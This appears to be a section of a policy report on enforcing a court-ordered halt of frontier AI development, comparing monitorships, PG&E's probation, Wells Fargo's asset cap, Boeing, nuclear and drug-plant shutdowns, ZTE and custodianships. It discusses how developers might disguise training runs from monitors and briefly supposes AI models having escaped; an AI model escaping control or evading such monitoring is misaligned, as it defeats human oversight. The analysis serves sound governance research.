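If one breach is expected without a monitor, the chance of at least one is about 63%. A monitor that cuts the expected number by 25% lowers that chance to about 53%. Lowering it to 5% would require preventing about 95% of breaches. The starting figure of one breach is only an illustration, but for any plausible figure, a 25% cut leaves most of the risk in place.

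A halt monitor might do better than 25%. The monitors in the study were trying to improve a whole company's compliance, and most had nothing like a computing log that would show a breach within hours. Some could only advise, while the monitor at Bristol-Myers Squibb could require any step he thought necessary to comply with the agreement.

The study also provides little evidence about compliance with a single ban. When Gallo and colleagues excluded later violations of the kind that had led to the monitor's appointment, their results hardly changed. The measured improvement therefore does not depend on the offence the monitor was sent to stop. A monitor could have reduced a company's warehouse safety fines while missing bribes abroad.

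### Interviews and later studies

Fourteen years earlier, Ford and Hess had concluded from interviews that monitorships were significantly less ambitious than the government had suggested in its announcements, and might not achieve their goals consistently. They blamed the combined effect of many decisions, including the scope of the settlement, the choice of monitor and the arrangements after the monitor left.

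Before there were monitors, courts sent trustees into corrupt labour unions. These trustees published no reports and had hardly any contact with each other, so each had to invent a strategy. Some succeeded and others did not. If a court halted several AI developers at once, it should let their monitors share what they learn, because a trick that one company uses to disguise a training run will probably occur to another.

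None of the main later studies settles whether Gallo and colleagues are right. The closest in subject, Shirley (2023) in *Crime and Punishment*, compared listed companies that signed deferred or non-prosecution agreements with companies that pleaded guilty. Those that signed agreements were less likely to face another criminal prosecution or an accounting case from the SEC, but more likely to break federal, state and local regulations afterwards. Shirley presents this as confirmation of the relapse after monitors leave, but it is weak confirmation because many of the agreements did not require a monitor and the study does not analyze those that did separately.

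Files, Martin and Sun (2025) report more encouraging results in *Forced Remediation*, a study of monitors that regulators imposed after breaches of securities law. Monitors with specific duties to oversee accounting were associated with a better corporate culture, more credible financial reports and more corrections of past accounts while they were in place. The results depended on the scope of the monitor's job, which fits the case for giving a halt monitor a short list of things to check. However, correcting old accounts is much easier than preventing a new offence.

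In February 2026, *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* still described the empirical research as limited. New data will be slow to arrive because there are few new monitorships. The Justice Department's Fraud Section imposed five in 2022, none in the next two years and one in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Building Trust From Day One*.

Researchers also have no clear standard for judging whether a monitorship has worked, as Chen and Haugh complain in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Hui Chen on Corporate Compliance and Remaking Corporate Monitorships*.

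### Pacific Gas and Electric

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest electricity company, is the most troubling case of a company that kept doing serious harm under supervision. One of its gas pipelines exploded in 2010, killing eight people (PBS, *Many Californians still trapped years after PG&E fires*). A jury convicted the company in 2016, and it spent the next five years on probation with a court-appointed monitor.

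In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022), Judge William Alsup counted at least 31 wildfires that PG&E had started while on probation. They burned nearly 1.5 million acres and 23,956 structures, and killed 113 people. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over one of the fires, the 2018 Camp Fire. Probation was meant to rehabilitate the company, and Alsup wrote that he "must acknowledge failure".

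Judge Alsup and the monitor both knew that PG&E had for decades neglected to clear trees near its power lines and that its inspection contractors did sloppy work, so lack of information was not the main problem. Alsup eventually made the company hire at least thirty inspectors of its own, and regretted not requiring more. He estimated that PG&E was still at least seven years behind on clearing trees when probation ended.

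The court also hesitated to use the power it had. After the fires of 2017, Alsup proposed requiring PG&E to switch off lines threatened by uncleared trees before a windstorm. The company objected strongly, partly because customers depended on the electricity, and he reluctantly dropped the idea. PG&E later adopted a similar programme voluntarily, and in its first year, 2019, none of the company's local distribution lines started a fire, despite severe storms. Customers complained about the power cuts, and PG&E relaxed its criteria for making them. In 2020 a tree fell on a live line and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people.

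A halted AI developer might likewise introduce a strict approval system for large computing jobs, then loosen it after researchers complained about delays. The court order should therefore include the approval system, so that the company needs the court's permission to weaken it.

On the day the Dixie Fire started in July 2021, PG&E learned at dawn that two customers on a remote line had lost power. It took more than nine hours to reach the fault and left the line live in the meantime, although the only other customer was a railway with backup batteries. A fallen tree resting on the wire slowly heated until it caught fire. The court concluded that PG&E preferred to keep power flowing until it knew of an actual or imminent fire. Under a rule like OpenAI's, which stops the activity unless responders can quickly rule out danger, PG&E would have cut the power hours earlier.

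KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'* reports that PG&E defended its record, telling the judge that its grid was "fundamentally safer" than in January 2017. It was spending $1.4 billion a year on trees, up from $400 million. Its lawyers argued that vilifying workers and treating honest mistakes as crimes would make it harder to recruit the people who could prevent fires.

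PG&E has a point about the size of the task, since nobody could have cleared decades of neglected trees in a year or two. Drought also made the fires worse, and there might have been more fires without the monitor and the judge. The monitor reported significant improvements in gas operations, the business that had led to the conviction. But in the final report, the monitor called PG&E's wildfire record plainly inadequate, and the company's extra spending did not stop its lines from starting deadly fires.

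A custodian would have inherited the same trees and the same shortage of trained inspectors. It would have made the most difference before a storm, when it could have switched off the dangerous lines without persuading anyone. Stopping a training run is more like switching off a line than clearing trees, so this comparison favours giving someone outside the company the authority to stop a run.

PG&E's probation ended on schedule in January 2022, even though the judge still considered the company a menace. Prosecutors declined to ask for more than the five-year maximum. California's utilities regulator (CPUC) had already made a successor to the court's monitor a condition of approving PG&E's plan to leave bankruptcy. It made the company's shareholders pay for the new monitor, whose work is due to continue through 2027.

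## Holding a supervised firm at a limit or a standstill

PG&E's judge had to change how a huge company carried out thousands of tasks. Regulators sometimes give a supervised firm a much simpler order, to stay below a numerical limit or to stop until the regulator agrees it can resume. The firm's managers usually keep their jobs. These orders are the closest precedents for a halt on AI development.

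| | The order | Who checked | How long it lasted | Did the firm keep to it? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Total assets no higher than at the end of 2017 | Fed examiners and outside reviewers | February 2018 to June 2025 | Yes, with one official exemption | The Fed accepted the bank's reforms |
| Boeing | No more than 38 new 737 MAX jets a month | Federal inspectors in the factory | January 2024 to October 2025, then higher limits | Apparently, but output was well below the limit at first | Increases in steps, each after a review |
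| Davis-Besse reactor | No restart without approval | A special panel and its inspectors | March 2002 to March 2004 | Yes | Approval to restart |
| McNeil drug plant | No production until an expert and the regulator approve | The expert, then the regulator | March 2011 to 2015 | No known breach | The regulator's clearance |
| ZTE | No American parts or technology | The US Commerce Department | April to July 2018 | Apparently | The president's intervention and a new settlement |

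All five cases are well known, but a limit that a regulator quietly failed to enforce probably would not be. The cases help explain why limits hold or fail, but they can't show how often each happens.

### Wells Fargo's asset cap

Employees at Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks, had opened millions of accounts that customers never asked for. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve issued an order, which every director of the bank had to sign, barring the bank from growing until it improved its governance and risk management. The bank could still take deposits and make loans, according to the Fed's announcement, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018).

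The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) set the limit with a simple formula:

(average assets this quarter + average assets last quarter) ÷ 2 ≤ total assets on 31 December 2017

The limit came to about $1.95 trillion. The bank already reported these figures to the Fed, so nobody had to invent a measurement or argue about what counted as growth. The averaging gave the bank some slack, because it could follow a quarter at $1.90 trillion with one at $2.00 trillion. The first test date was 30 June, almost five months after the order.

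Averaging the limit and delaying the first measurement did little harm at a bank, whose size changes slowly, but either would ruin a halt on AI training. Under an averaged limit, a developer could sit idle for one quarter and then put two quarters' allowance into a single run. A developer with five months until the first measurement could finish a run before then. A halt order should therefore limit each run as well as the total, starting on the first day.

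To get the cap lifted, the bank had to write reform plans that the Fed accepted, carry them out, and pass a review by outside experts acceptable to the Fed. The original deadline for that review was 30 September 2018. The Fed did not lift the cap until 3 June 2025, after the review and its own assessment were complete (Federal Reserve, 2025). The rest of the order lasted until March 2026, when the Fed announced that the bank had completed a second outside review (Federal Reserve, 2026).

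Wells Fargo kept to the Fed's limit on its assets. At the end of 2018 it had $1.895 trillion in assets, 3% less than a year earlier, according to *Fed shackles weigh on Wells Fargo*. In the first full quarter after the Fed lifted the cap, assets rose by $82 billion and passed $2 trillion for the first time, as *Wells Fargo assets surpass $2trn as cap lift fuels expansion* reports. This suggests that the cap had been holding the bank back, at least towards the end. Earlier, Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually* quoted the chief executive, Charlie Scharf, as saying that the cap was not a material limitation given deposits and loan demand at the time.

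Over the same years that it kept to a numerical limit, the bank violated a much vaguer order. The OCC told it in 2018 to fix its compliance work and later fined it for violating that order, according to Dodd Frank Update. A letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats lists further penalties, including $35 million to the SEC for failing to act in investment clients' best interests. Stopping growth is easier than repairing a bank's controls, but that is also a reason to ask a halted AI developer to keep to a limit rather than to fix how it runs itself.

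Wells Fargo changed what it held under the cap. *How the Fed's asset cap changed Wells Fargo* reports that the bank cut its cash and expanded its reverse repo business, which is short-term lending against securities. *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo* reports that its risk-weighted assets, which count riskier holdings more heavily, rose slightly in 2018, from 64.6% to 65.8% of total assets, while other large banks became less risky. An AI developer under a computing limit would have the same incentive to get more out of each unit of computing, and far more room to do it.

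The cap stayed in place despite one serious attempt to suspend it. When the pandemic began, the bank's representatives pressed the Fed for relief, according to American Banker's *Fed eases Wells Fargo's asset cap to allow for more business lending*. Axios' *Fed temporarily lifts Wells Fargo's growth restrictions* (2020) reported the bank's argument that the cap stopped it from lending more to struggling small businesses. The Fed agreed to exclude loans made under two federal relief programmes from the cap for as long as the programmes ran. In return, the Federal Reserve (2020) required the bank to give any benefits from those loans to the US Treasury or to approved nonprofits that helped small businesses.

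This is a good template for exceptions to an AI halt. Suppose a government urgently needed a new model to find software flaws. The developer could train that one model under supervision, provided it made no money from the model and kept no right to build on it afterwards. A developer that still asked for the exception would probably have a genuine reason.

It is hard to argue that the Fed let the bank off early, although the cap ended under an administration that wanted lighter supervision. The cap had lasted more than seven years. Michael Barr, who had led the Fed's supervision until a few months earlier and favoured a stricter approach, called its removal "successful remediation to the required standard" in a statement quoted in Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025).

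### Boeing's production limit

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. On 24 January the FAA (2024) announced that it would not allow any increase in MAX production or any new production line until Boeing had resolved its quality problems.

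The FAA at first gave no number or end date for its limit on Boeing's MAX production, according to Oman Observer's *FAA bars Boeing from increasing MAX output but ends partial grounding*. The limit later became 38 aircraft a month. Boeing had planned to reach that rate by the end of 2023, and its supplier schedule called for 42 a month by February 2024.

The FAA put more inspectors in Boeing's factory at Renton, near Seattle, and in a major supplier's factory in Kansas. Its senior officials met Boeing weekly to go over performance figures and held a fuller review each month, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). Whitaker, who ran the FAA at the time, told senators that Boeing had to track a set of indicators with fixed limits, and that crossing a limit would trigger corrective action (*FAA Oversight of Boeing's Broken Safety Culture*, 2024).

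The FAA also had an older and stronger control. Since 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people, it had issued the airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX itself, a job it normally delegates to the manufacturer. An airline cannot fly a plane without this certificate, so Boeing would have needed the FAA to sign off on each surplus aircraft. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing issue some certificates again in alternate weeks, partly to free inspectors to watch assembly (FAA 2025).

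Boeing's compliance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the limit kept the company from building as many planes as it wanted for about half a year at most. The investigations and a strike of almost eight weeks kept output well below 38 a month in 2024, according to Value The Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. Boeing reached the limit only in the second quarter of 2025. The FAA raised it to 42 that October (Yamat and Funk, 2025).

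The later increases may be more useful to someone designing a halt. Boeing raises production by about five aircraft a month at a time, roughly six months apart, and the FAA conducts a review before each increase. The agency approved 47 a month in May 2026, and *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) reports that Boeing wants 52 next. Boeing has also opened a 737 line at Everett, but as of late November it still had to complete an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from that line, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

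A court could release an AI developer from a halt in similar steps, raising the computing limit after each review. But according to AviationPros, Boeing tested its production system at 47 aircraft a month before the final review for that rate began. An AI developer can't do an equivalent test, because a trial run at the next limit would produce the model that the review is supposed to decide about.

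The FAA was much better at limiting the number of aircraft Boeing built than at finding what was wrong with them. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that those processes were not effective. Shepardson's *US says FAA oversight of Boeing production 'not effective'* reports that the inspector general found the agency's audits too limited to identify key problems on the production line. Inspectors at an AI developer may likewise catch every unapproved run but misjudge what the approved ones are for.

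### Davis-Besse and reactors kept shut

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a standing procedure for reactors that stay shut because of serious equipment or management problems, currently set out in *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023). The commission sets up a special panel, which agrees on a checklist of problems the owner must fix and directs the inspections. The owner cannot restart the reactor until the commission approves.

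The best-known case is Davis-Besse, where resident inspectors had missed a hole in the reactor's lid. Workers found it in March 2002 while repairing a nozzle during a refuelling shutdown. Only a thin steel liner still held back the reactor's high-pressure water at that spot. On 13 March the NRC sent the owner a letter confirming that the owner had agreed not to restart the reactor without the commission's approval (NRC 2004). The letter was not a formal order, but the commission could have issued one at any time, and the owner knew it.

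The reactor stayed off for two years. In December 2003 inspectors judged that the operators were not ready to run it, which delayed the restart further. In *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004), Grobe, the panel's chairman, recommended approval along with a binding order for follow-up checks. The commission lifted the restriction on 8 March 2004. The follow-up order required outside assessments of the plant every year for five years.

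One item on the checklist required the owner to work out how long the damage had existed and what chances it had missed to find it sooner (NRC 2004). A developer that broke a halt should have to work out the same things about the breach, because the missed chances would show which checks had failed.

Inspectors who had overlooked the hole for years had no trouble enforcing the shutdown. GAO found in 2004 that the NRC should have discovered the corrosion but had worked from inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant. Inspectors can tell whether a reactor is running without such detailed information, because a running reactor sends hundreds of megawatts into the grid. A large training run is similarly easy to detect, but a few researchers testing ideas on a handful of chips are harder to detect, as the corrosion was.

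The NRC was much less firm before anyone found the hole. In 2001, after inspectors discovered cracked nozzles at another plant, NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by 31 December. The owner wanted to wait until its planned refuelling at the end of March, and they settled on 16 February. The commission's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made this decision largely to save the owner money, though the commission's chairman rejected that finding. The owner had also given the NRC false information about its past inspections of the lid, and in 2006 it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution for doing so.

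A regulator that hesitated to stop a running reactor for six weeks then kept the same reactor shut for two years. By then it had much better evidence, but it also no longer had to justify interrupting a profitable business, as its staff had in 2001. From March 2002 the owner had to justify restarting the reactor. This is another reason to require approval before a large AI training run, because a judge will find it much harder to interrupt a run that has already cost $500 million.

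Fort Calhoun in Nebraska had a shutdown about as long as Davis-Besse's two years. It had a flood and an electrical fire in 2011 and stayed shut until December 2013, and the NRC later revised its procedure to include what its panel had learned there, according to the NRC's *Change Notice 18-006* (2018).

### Drug plants and outside experts

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually closes a drug plant through a consent decree. The company stops production and hires an outside expert in manufacturing standards, who inspects the plant and certifies in writing that the company has fixed it. The FDA then inspects the plant itself and decides whether production can resume. The expert might be too lenient because the company pays them, but a lenient certificate does little for the company because it must still satisfy the FDA.

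McNeil, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that made Children's Tylenol, closed its plant in Fort Washington, Pennsylvania, in April 2010 after finding quality problems. A decree in March 2011 made the voluntary closure legally binding. The FDA did not clear the plant until 2015, even though the owner was rich, had admitted the problems and badly wanted to reopen.

Under the decree, the FDA could fine McNeil $15,000 for each day of a breach and another $15,000 for each violation, up to $10 million a year. Fines of that size would barely affect a frontier AI developer, which might treat them as an ordinary operating expense. Johnson & Johnson probably had other reasons to comply. If it had secretly made medicine in a plant under a federal injunction, it would have risked being held in contempt of court, and it would have had to sell the medicine through pharmacies that knew the plant was closed.

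In 2012 a decree against Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, stopped several of the company's plants from making drugs for the American market. It also let the FDA extend the same terms to any other Ranbaxy plant that failed an inspection, without a new lawsuit. The agency added a plant at Mohali in 2013. In January 2014 it added another at Toansa, where staff had retested failed materials until they got acceptable results. An order halting an AI developer should have a similar clause, so that it can be extended to new data centres, subsidiaries and joint ventures.

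The FDA is more lenient when patients depend on a plant. In 2010 it let Genzyme keep a contaminated factory near Boston running under outside supervision, because its drugs for rare diseases had few substitutes. In February 2022 Abbott stopped making infant formula at its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, after several babies who had drunk its formula became ill. The country soon ran short of formula. On 16 May Abbott and the FDA agreed on a decree that required an outside expert and set conditions for reopening, and the plant restarted on 4 June.

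Abbott had been working on repairs since February, so the work took longer than those 19 days. Still, McNeil waited four years under a similar decree. Parents could buy another brand of children's painkiller, but in the spring of 2022 many of them couldn't find formula at all.

### ZTE's broken promise and the export ban

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, secretly broke a promise to stop selling US technology to Iran. American investigators began looking into the sales in 2012, and ZTE assured them through its lawyers that it had ended the business. It then resumed the sales through another Chinese company and had a team of employees remove the evidence from its databases, to hide it from the forensic accountants working for its own lawyers. The lawyers unknowingly passed false statements to the US government.

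ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay a large fine and accept a court-appointed monitor. The Commerce Department suspended a seven-year ban on its buying American goods. The next year ZTE admitted it had lied about punishing 35 employees, most of whom had received their full bonuses. Commerce imposed the ban on 15 April 2018.

On 9 May ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. It could not make phones without American chips and software. Because its suppliers obeyed the ban, no inspector had to enter a ZTE factory to enforce it.

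Four days later President Trump wrote that he was working with China's president to get ZTE back into business, and that too many Chinese jobs had been lost. In June Commerce agreed to a new settlement. ZTE had to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept a team of compliance coordinators for ten years. Commerce would choose the coordinators, who would answer to it and check the company's exports in real time. Commerce lifted the ban on 13 July, after 89 days, and imposed a new ten-year ban but suspended it. The Senate voted to restore the original penalty, but Congress later dropped the idea.

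The government still gained something after Trump intervened, since few companies have ever accepted such intrusive terms. But the ban ended because of trade diplomacy, and ZTE had done nothing in those three months to show that it had become more honest. The coordinators' reports are secret, so outsiders can't judge how well the team has worked. In 2022 a federal judge in Texas found that ZTE had broken its separate criminal probation, in a case about visa fraud, but let the probation end without further punishment.

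### Which conditions an AI halt would meet

Inspectors could count or see what the successful orders restricted, whether that was assets, finished aircraft or a running reactor. Computing for large training runs passes that test. Research ideas do not, and over a long halt this would undermine the computing limit itself. The Fed could leave its number alone for seven years because a dollar of assets meant much the same at the end as at the beginning. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling threefold each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, then over the life of the Wells Fargo cap:

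3^7.3 ≈ 3,000

A run at the limit in the final months could match one that would have needed about 3,000 times as much computation at the start. The halt would presumably slow that progress inside the company, but researchers elsewhere would keep publishing, so a court would have to lower the limit regularly. Neither the Fed nor the FAA ever had to do that.

Wells Fargo, Boeing and Davis-Besse's owner already needed a regulator's permission to do business before anything went wrong, so refusing them permission to expand or restart was a small legal step. American AI developers need no comparable licence. The drug decrees are therefore the better legal model, because they use a settlement to impose a new approval requirement on one company. However, the FDA and FAA also have leverage because they control sales. Boeing gains nothing from an aircraft it can't deliver, but an AI developer can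 immediately use an unreleased model in its own research.

Each regulator could also impose a harsher penalty. The Fed's order allowed it to add further restrictions if Wells Fargo made too little progress, and ZTE faced near-closure. The ZTE case suggests that a penalty can be too severe to last. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the ZTE ban would be to stop chipmakers and cloud companies from supplying it. Stopping chip sales would hurt more slowly than the ban on ZTE, because a phone maker needs a constant supply of parts, while a developer's existing chips keep running for years. Cutting off rented computing would work immediately, but it would also hurt the public if the developer served its customers from the same rented chips. A penalty that removed only the clusters used for training would be easier for officials to impose and keep in place.

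ZTE could hide violations more easily than the other four firms. A bank's depositors and borrowers have their own records of what it owes and owns, finished jets are parked outside the factory, and a drug company needs shops to sell its pills. ZTE made its forbidden sales through a middleman in ordinary shipments, and investigators took years to prove them. Small AI experiments on chips rented through a friendly company would be more like ZTE's exports, which even its own lawyers believed had stopped.

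A halt on new models has one advantage over several of these precedents because customers would keep the models they already use. In this respect it resembles the Wells Fargo cap more than the closure at Sturgis. Pressure to lift it would probably come less from the public than from investors, suppliers and politicians worried about foreign rivals.

That pressure can still work. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months and stopped work on 33 wells. Companies that supplied ships and services to the rigs sued, and within four weeks a judge in New Orleans blocked the order, partly because the government had not explained why one rig's failure made all the others dangerous. The government issued a new suspension in July and lifted it in October, seven weeks early. A court that halted five AI developers because one company's models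 had escaped would invite the same objection, so it should have evidence about each developer.

Most of these firms also knew what they had to do to be released. Wells Fargo, Boeing, McNeil and the owner of Davis-Besse spent their time under restriction fixing specific faults, and cheating would have put their release at risk. If a halt lasts until someone works out how to build advanced AI safely, the company has no specific faults to fix and may not be able to earn its release by its own efforts. Staged increases like Boeing's could partly solve this problem if a court can define a first step safe enough to grant.

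Falling behind competitors may also matter more in AI. The finance professor Siddharth Vij estimates, in InsuranceNewsNet's *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends*, that the cap cost Wells Fargo 2.2% of all US bank deposits. The bank put up with that for years and started growing again as soon as it could. An AI developer whose leaders think the first company to automate its research will stay ahead permanently would have much more reason to cheat than Wells Fargo did, unless the halt also covered its rivals.

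## Comparing cost and intrusion with full takeover

Wells Fargo lost deposits because of its asset cap, and would have lost them whoever enforced it. Most of an AI developer's losses under a halt would also be the same under a monitor or a custodian, since its training chips would stand idle and its next model would earn nothing. A fair comparison of the two should therefore leave out the cost of the halt and count only the overseers' pay and the disruption they cause to permitted work.

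The halt itself is probably the largest of the three costs. Scher and colleagues' figures imply a price of about $31,000 per H100, so 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion. If the chips are obsolete after five years, leaving them idle wastes more than $600 million a year, although the company could recover some of that by using them to serve customers.

Monitoring can also look cheaper when it fails to enforce the halt, because a company that secretly continues some forbidden research loses less money than one that stops.

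### What monitors have charged

Public figures on what monitors charge are old and patchy. The best set is in *Corporate Crime* (Larence 2009), GAO testimony to Congress that drew on a survey of 13 monitored companies. The Daily Journal, a Californian legal newspaper, reported several more. *United States v. Apple Inc.; Texas v. Apple Inc* (2015), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, disclosed what Apple paid its monitor.

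| Monitored firm | Team or hourly rate | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight unnamed companies, up to 2009 | Top rates from $290 to $895 across the survey | $200,000 to $38.7 million in total | Larence |
| Zimmer, artificial joints, 2007 | John Ashcroft's firm | Up to $52 million expected | Daily Journal |
| AIG, insurance, from 2005 | James Cole's law firm | About $20 million | Daily Journal |
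| Two unnamed companies, 2005 and 2012 | Up to four accountants and lawyers on foreign visits | Secret | Daily Journal |
| Apple, 2013 to 2015 | $1,100 plus 15% at first, later $1,000 | $138,432 billed in the first two weeks | Second Circuit |

The median of the eight totals in the first row is $4.8 million, or roughly $7 million in today's prices. That is far below Gallo and colleagues' estimated average of $30 million to $50 million, perhaps because press reports concentrate on the most expensive cases.

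AIG's monitor cost little compared with the company's 2008 rescue, which took $182.5 billion of public money. Cole's job was to review certain complex transactions at the company's financial products subsidiary, and later its financial reporting and governance. He was still filing reports when that subsidiary nearly bankrupted AIG. A court could make a similar mistake by narrowing a halt monitor's mandate to save a few million dollars.

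Of the 13 companies that Larence describes, seven objected to the scope or amount of their monitors' work and only three to the hourly rate. Nine thought the total cost was reasonable. One company had 20 to 30 lawyers billing it every day, and said they attended meetings unrelated to the case, including a community service organisation's meeting. Another, a small firm, said its monitor filed no reports for two years and then charged heavily to catch up.

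The companies could do little about this. Ten of the 13 said their contract either had no clause on dismissing the monitor or expressly forbade it. One company asked the federal prosecutor to step in over fees it considered unreasonable. The prosecutor declined, and the company signed the contract because it did not want to begin on bad terms. Larence (2009), in interim testimony that June also called *Corporate Crime*, reported that two companies felt they had little leverage because the monitor could find that they had broken their agreement. A halt monitor needs that sort of independence, but the company should be able to take a billing dispute to the judge.

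Two smaller cases suggest that checking compliance with a ban can cost less than reforming a company. In one, an outside auditor had to verify that a company had fully closed the line of business where the crime took place, and the Justice Department decided the job was too limited to count as a monitorship. In the other, a drug company had to certify that it had not filled prescriptions for unapproved uses of one of its drugs, and prosecutors thought they could easily check its prescription records at the end. An AI developer's computing logs are comparable to those records, but the developer also keeps its chips and researchers, so a check at the end would come too late.

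Current policy aims to limit what monitors cost. Besides capping hourly rates and approving budgets, Galeotti requires a monitor's costs to be proportionate to the seriousness of the crime and the company's profits, size and risk. The budget must state how many people will work on the job and for how many hours. Prosecutors, the company and the monitor must also meet at least twice a year, partly to prevent the monitor from overreaching. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Reprioritizes Corporate Enforcement with Key Policy Revisions* adds that the Criminal Division began reviewing existing monitorships to narrow or end them. Debevoise & Plimpton's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) reports that since March 2026 the whole department has promised not to impose monitors on companies that report their own misconduct and cooperate fully.

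Measuring the monitor's cost against a past crime makes little sense for a halt, because the developer may not have committed a crime. A court could instead tie the budget to the amount of computing the monitor has to watch.

### A worked example for an AI developer

Suppose a court gives a halted developer a monitoring team of 40 specialists, who each work 1,800 hours a year and charge $600 an hour:

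40 × 1,800 × $600 = $43.2 million a year

Forty people is a large team for AI evaluation, since METR has six at Anthropic, but someone has to keep watch at night during a halt. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five people. A team of 40 could fill three seats and have about 25 people left to visit data centres, interview staff and read code. The rate, which comes to $1.08 million a year for each specialist, is within the range that companies reported in 2009 and well below what Apple paid. It should attract good engineers, though perhaps not the very best.

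Other team sizes and rates give these yearly costs:

| | $300 an hour | $600 an hour | $1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 specialists | $10.8 million | $21.6 million | $36 million |
| 40 specialists | $21.6 million | $43.2 million | $72 million |
| 100 specialists | $54 million | $108 million | $180 million |

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. The team of 40 would cost about 0.2% of that, and the most expensive team in the table would cost 0.9%. OpenAI spends more than it earns, so comparing the bill with revenue slightly overstates how easily the company could pay it. Still, no leading developer could plausibly argue that it can't afford a monitor.

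A start-up with a big cluster and no product could argue that it can't afford the monitors. If it had $200 million in revenue, a team large enough to watch the cluster day and night would cost more than a fifth of that. The government should probably pay part of the bill in such a case, because a smaller team would leave the cluster unwatched at night.

These sums leave out the cost of running the AI models that would read most of the logs. If the monthly bill matched the $400,000 that METR and Redwood Research spent at OpenAI, it would add $4.8 million a year.

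Disruption could cost nearly as much as the fees. If 1,000 technical staff each lost an hour a week to questions and approvals for 48 weeks a year, the company would lose $28.8 million of their time, at the same $600 an hour. Managers might also avoid useful projects they are allowed to pursue, as the fall in patent applications at monitored firms suggests.

Qualified people would be harder to find than the money, since putting a team of 40 at each of the five companies named in the San Francisco lawsuit would take 200 specialists.

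### What a custodian adds to the bill

A custodian would need most of the same specialists, plus lawyers, accountants and executives to run the company. At FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, an outsider took over from the founder in November 2022, and professional fees approached $1 billion in a little over two years. Much of that paid for tracing missing assets and sorting out creditors' claims, which a solvent AI developer would not need. But the case shows how quickly the bills can grow when outsiders run a complicated technology company.

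A takeover would probably do more harm by driving staff away than through its fees. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. A government custodian would be less popular than that board. Researchers who only want to build the next model might leave under a monitor too, so only the extra departures count against a takeover. Those would still matter, because some of the people leaving would know how to keep the existing models secure, and departing staff would take their knowledge to competitors. If the halt covered every American developer, some of those competitors would be abroad.

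The government might also have to compensate the owners. Two Supreme Court cases suggest that this is more likely if it takes possession of a business than if it orders the business to stop. In 1943 the government seized coal mines to prevent a strike, left the managers running them and ordered higher wages. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Court upheld an award to one owner for the resulting losses. The government also ordered non-essential gold mines to close during the war, to free miners and equipment for other work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Court decided that the government owed their owners nothing, partly because it had never occupied or used the mines.

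These were wartime measures, and courts now look more closely at rules that destroy the value of property. A developer could therefore claim compensation for a long halt even under a monitor. But appointing a custodian would give the developer a second and probably stronger claim, because it could blame its losses on the custodian's many business decisions.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The largest American conservatorship began on 6 September 2008, when the Federal Housing Finance Agency took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The two companies owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion in mortgages, and the housing crash had left them close to collapse. The agency acquired the powers of their directors, managers and shareholders and replaced both chief executives. Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary, called the arrangement a "time out", but it had still not ended 17 years later.

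The Treasury put about $191 billion into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and had received more than $300 billion in dividends by 2019. Neither figure measures the cost of conservatorship, because the Treasury's money mostly covered mortgage losses and the dividends came from the housing recovery. A government that took over an AI developer could still face a similar bill. If investors stopped funding a halted company that was losing money, a private owner could close or sell it, but a government custodian would be under great pressure to keep its services running at public expense.

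The lawsuits lasted more than a decade, and many challenged a 2012 change that sent almost all of the companies' profits to the Treasury. The Supreme Court decided in 2021 that the agency had acted within its powers, and an appeals court rejected shareholders' claims for compensation in 2022. But in 2023 a jury awarded shareholders $612 million for breach of an implied duty to treat them fairly. Congress had given the agency its powers by statute before it used them, which helped the government in court, but the owners of an AI developer have had no such warning.

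The government also became answerable for decisions that would not normally reach Congress, such as executive pay. In 2011 the agency approved about $13 million in bonuses for ten executives, and after a public outcry Congress banned such bonuses. In 2015 Congress capped the chief executives' pay at $600,000 a year. Mortgage companies can find competent managers for that salary, but some AI researchers earn many times as much, and a custodian who could not match their pay would lose them.

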